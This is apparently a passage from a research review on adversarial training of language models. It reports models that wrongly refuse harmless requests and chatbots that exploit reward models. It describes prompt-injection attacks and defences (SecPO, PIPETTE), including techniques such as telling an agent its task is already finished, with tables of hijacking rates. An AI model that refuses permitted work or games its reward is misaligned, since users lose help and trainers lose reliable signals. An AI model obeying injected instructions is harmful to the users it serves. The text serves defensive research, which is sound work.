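A model can most easily lower its loss on harmful requests by refusing everything. R2D2 includes a loss on harmless conversations to prevent this, and its model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 6.5 for a similar model. But Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model often refused harmless requests. It had learned to react to the grammar of its training examples, most of which were commands. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it was phrased as a polite question. It also answered harmful requests that were politely worded.

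Common benchmarks did not reveal the problem because they present questions without the chat format applied to real users' messages. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore wrote 40 harmless commands in the style of the harmful ones and counted refusals by hand. Their own models refused far fewer of these than R2D2's did.

Latent adversarial training gave contradictory results on harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their Llama 3 model complied with 99.8% of them, but when Liu and colleagues tested the method, compliance fell from 92.4% to 0.4% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 94.8% to 55.2% on Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and colleagues used XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues used requests written by GPT-4 and detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. The models also differed, but a gap this large suggests that evaluations need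 to test harmless requests thoroughly.

Self-RedTeam largely avoided unnecessary refusals by rewarding the attacker for provoking them. After training, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 94.9% of the XSTest questions. As the defender, it also answered 93.6% of the harmless requests that the WildJailbreak test had made to look suspicious when it could reason before answering, but only 52.8% when it could not.

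### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while it works, such as an email or a web page. The user's request is harmless, so refusing it is also a failure. The agent has to ignore the hidden instructions and still use the information around them.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to generate injections, because even the fastest gradient searches take about a processor-minute per example. It starts with a request and some accompanying data, and adds an instruction from another example to the data. An attacker model proposes eight versions of the injection, the current defender responds to each, and a judge model scores how far the defender followed the injection. After 30 rounds with feedback from the judge, the method trains the defender on the best of the 240 attempts. The 19,157 examples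 required about 4.6 million attempts, which took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors for an 8-billion-weight Llama model.

They also change the loss. Let y be the answer to the user's request and ŷ the answer to the injected instruction. For an input x and its injected version x′, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x')}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x')}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}\Big)$$

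where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, uses the original model's probabilities on x′ instead of x. But the original model tends to follow the injection, so this sets a low standard.

Suppose that the original model's log-probability is 30 higher for ŷ than for y on the injected input, but 50 higher for y than for ŷ on the clean input. Partway through training, the new model gives the two answers equal probability on the injected input. With β = 0.1, the older loss gives this example a weight of about 0.05 in the next update, because the new model already does better than the original did on the injected input. The new loss gives it a weight of 0.99, because the new model still falls far short of the original's preference for y on the clean input. CAPO had already compared the attacked model with the original on clean input in 2024, because this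 made training more stable.

The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for Qwen3.6-27B. AgentDojo and DTaP are collections of simulated agent tasks. None of these attacks was part of the training.

| Test | Original | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, 800 tries | 100.0 | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning, 10 tries | 98.1 | 94.0 | 1.8 |
| AgentDojo, genetic search, 800 tries | 81.3 | 78.8 | 8.8 |
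| DTaP, fixed attacks | 50.8 | 45.9 | 7.6 |

The improvement is large, and the model completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The AgentDojo search covered only 80 cases, so 8.8% represents seven successes.

Chen and colleagues trained this 27-billion-weight model on attacks reused from the Llama run, and it became about as robust as the Llama model that had trained on fresh attacks. Fixed batches of attacks had worked badly on census records and long film reviews. They may work better here because injections in ordinary language exploit weaknesses that many models share, while gradient attacks depend more on a particular model's weights.

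### PIPETTE and the value of varied attacks

Developers who train on saved attacks need to know which ones are worth saving. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two attack tools trained by reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks against the same small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and found 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and found 4,282.

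They then trained one copy of the model on each collection by reinforcement learning and tested both on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. Under the most successful attack, it followed the injected instruction in 19 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy.

He and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and with supervised training, in which the model imitates its own correct behaviour on clean inputs. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks were hijacked, and its last column covers the collection from their own attack tool.

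| Model and training | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks. Even 19 against 11 is only suggestive, since a standard test that treats the two results as independent gives a p-value of about 0.1. The tasks were also unusually hard, because He and colleagues chose ones that simple attacks had already broken on the undefended Qwen3-4B. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, sensibly advises reading the figures as a stress test.

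They attribute this to the tools repeatedly rewording a few techniques, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

PIPETTE's attack tool measures variety by technique instead. A language model describes how each successful injection works, and the program condenses these descriptions into a list of up to 32 basic techniques. A second language model rates how fully the known techniques explain a new injection, giving a score E between 0 and 1. The extra reward is

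$$r=\begin{cases}1-E & \text{if the injection works}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A working injection with E = 0.2 earns a reward of 0.8, while a rewording of an old technique, with E = 0.95, earns 0.05. The program rebuilds the list every 25 training steps and keeps old techniques on it, so the attacker can't return to them to earn the same rewards again.

This collection gave the best defence in all four settings. It was also the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. He and colleagues also didn't check the language model's ratings against human judgement.

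The second half of PIPETTE trains the agent. Supervised training had produced low hijacking rates partly by making agents less useful. Supervised training with RL-Hammer's attacks, for example, reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Llama completed from 40.2% to 15.5%. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final outcome caused smaller losses of usefulness in most cases, but it gives zero reward both to an agent that obeys an injection and to one that ignores the injection and then gives up on the task.

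PIPETTE adds a check before each action, in which the agent considers whether the material it has just read contains an instruction and whether the planned action serves the user's request. During training, the program also scores each token by comparing the agent's probabilities under two temporary prompts, one telling it to ignore the injection and the other telling it to obey. A token that is more likely under the first prompt gets a higher reward. The table shows, in per cent, how these changes affected Qwen3-4B under an attack that imitates the model's chat format.

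| Training | Hijacked | User's task completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 31.9 | 61.9 |
| Outcome reward only | 3.6 | 45.5 | 59.8 |
| With checks before each action | 2.4 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| With checks and token scores | 1.4 | 58.1 | 65.0 |

The checks mainly helped the agent finish the user's task during an attack, and the token scores restored its performance on ordinary tasks. PIPETTE reduced the average hijacking rate across five kinds of prewritten attack on AgentDojo to below 0.5% on both Qwen3-4B and Llama.

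Persistent attackers did better. He and colleagues ran two searches that could rewrite an injection about 250 times for each of the 40 hard tasks. The stronger search gave these results, in tasks hijacked:

| Model | Undefended | Earlier defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 | – | 4 |

The worst result is 10%, on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that its developer had already trained to prioritise trusted instructions. A stronger attacker would probably do better, since these searches used a model with only 4 billion weights to write the injections. PIPETTE also collects all its attacks from the original agent, so it misses any weaknesses that the training creates. Repeated rounds might find some of these, although the Go programs in similar experiments still lost to new adversaries after nine rounds.

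### Word changes and inserted sentences

A similar gap between kinds of attack appears in models that score text. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) study search models, which rank passages by relevance, and reward models, which rate chatbot answers during training. Success is easy to define for these models, because an irrelevant passage should never outrank a relevant one, and adding a random sentence to a good passage shouldn't raise its score.

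Each model was trained on several kinds of attack and tested on all of them. The table shows results for a reranker, a search model that reorders the initial results. The second column gives the average number of token swaps an attacker needed to make an irrelevant passage rank first, with failed attempts counted as 512. The third column gives the share of inserted sentences that raised a relevant passage's score.

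| Training | Edits needed | Insertions that worked | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 62 | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| Simple character and word edits | 106 | 23.0% | 62.1 |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 178 | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| PGD on embeddings | 76 | 20.1% | 62.2 |
| Inserted sentences and queries | 52 | 0.2% | 61.9 |
| Combination of all four | 151 | 0.3% | 62.4 |

Training on token swaps nearly tripled the number of edits an attacker needed but did not protect against inserted sentences. Training on inserted sentences almost eliminated the failures they caused but made token-swap attacks slightly easier. Protection carried over between attacks better in reward models, where training on insertions also raised the number of edits needed for a token-swap attack from 94 to 142.

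The gap may arise because a model can resist token swaps by penalising odd wording, which doesn't help when the inserted sentence reads naturally. Combining the methods worked well and slightly improved ordinary search quality. But with enough edits, token-swap attacks still succeeded on 94.5% of the irrelevant passages.

The combined training also made reward models somewhat harder to exploit. A chatbot in training acts as an adversary to its reward model because it learns to produce whatever scores highly. Tamber and colleagues trained some chatbots with the robust reward models and others with the ordinary one, then used another language model to compare their answers. Chatbots trained with the robust reward models won about 46% of comparisons, those trained with the ordinary one won 39–43%, and the rest were ties.

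### What developers do

He and colleagues say that companies commonly pair automated attacks with adversarial training. They cite a 2025 Google paper on defending Gemini, OpenAI's 2025 account of hardening its ChatGPT Atlas web browser, and reports from Meta and Microsoft.

The available comparisons cover whole products, so they can't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Chen and colleagues found that the fixed DTaP injections succeeded 20.8% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and they cite a published rate of 8.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The rate for their own defended Qwen model was 7.6%. Each model ran in different agent software, which can affect the result, and both companies have since released newer models. In the AgentDojo test with 800 tries per task, the Qwen model was about as secure as GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 is at least a hundred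 times larger, and it has several other defences around it.
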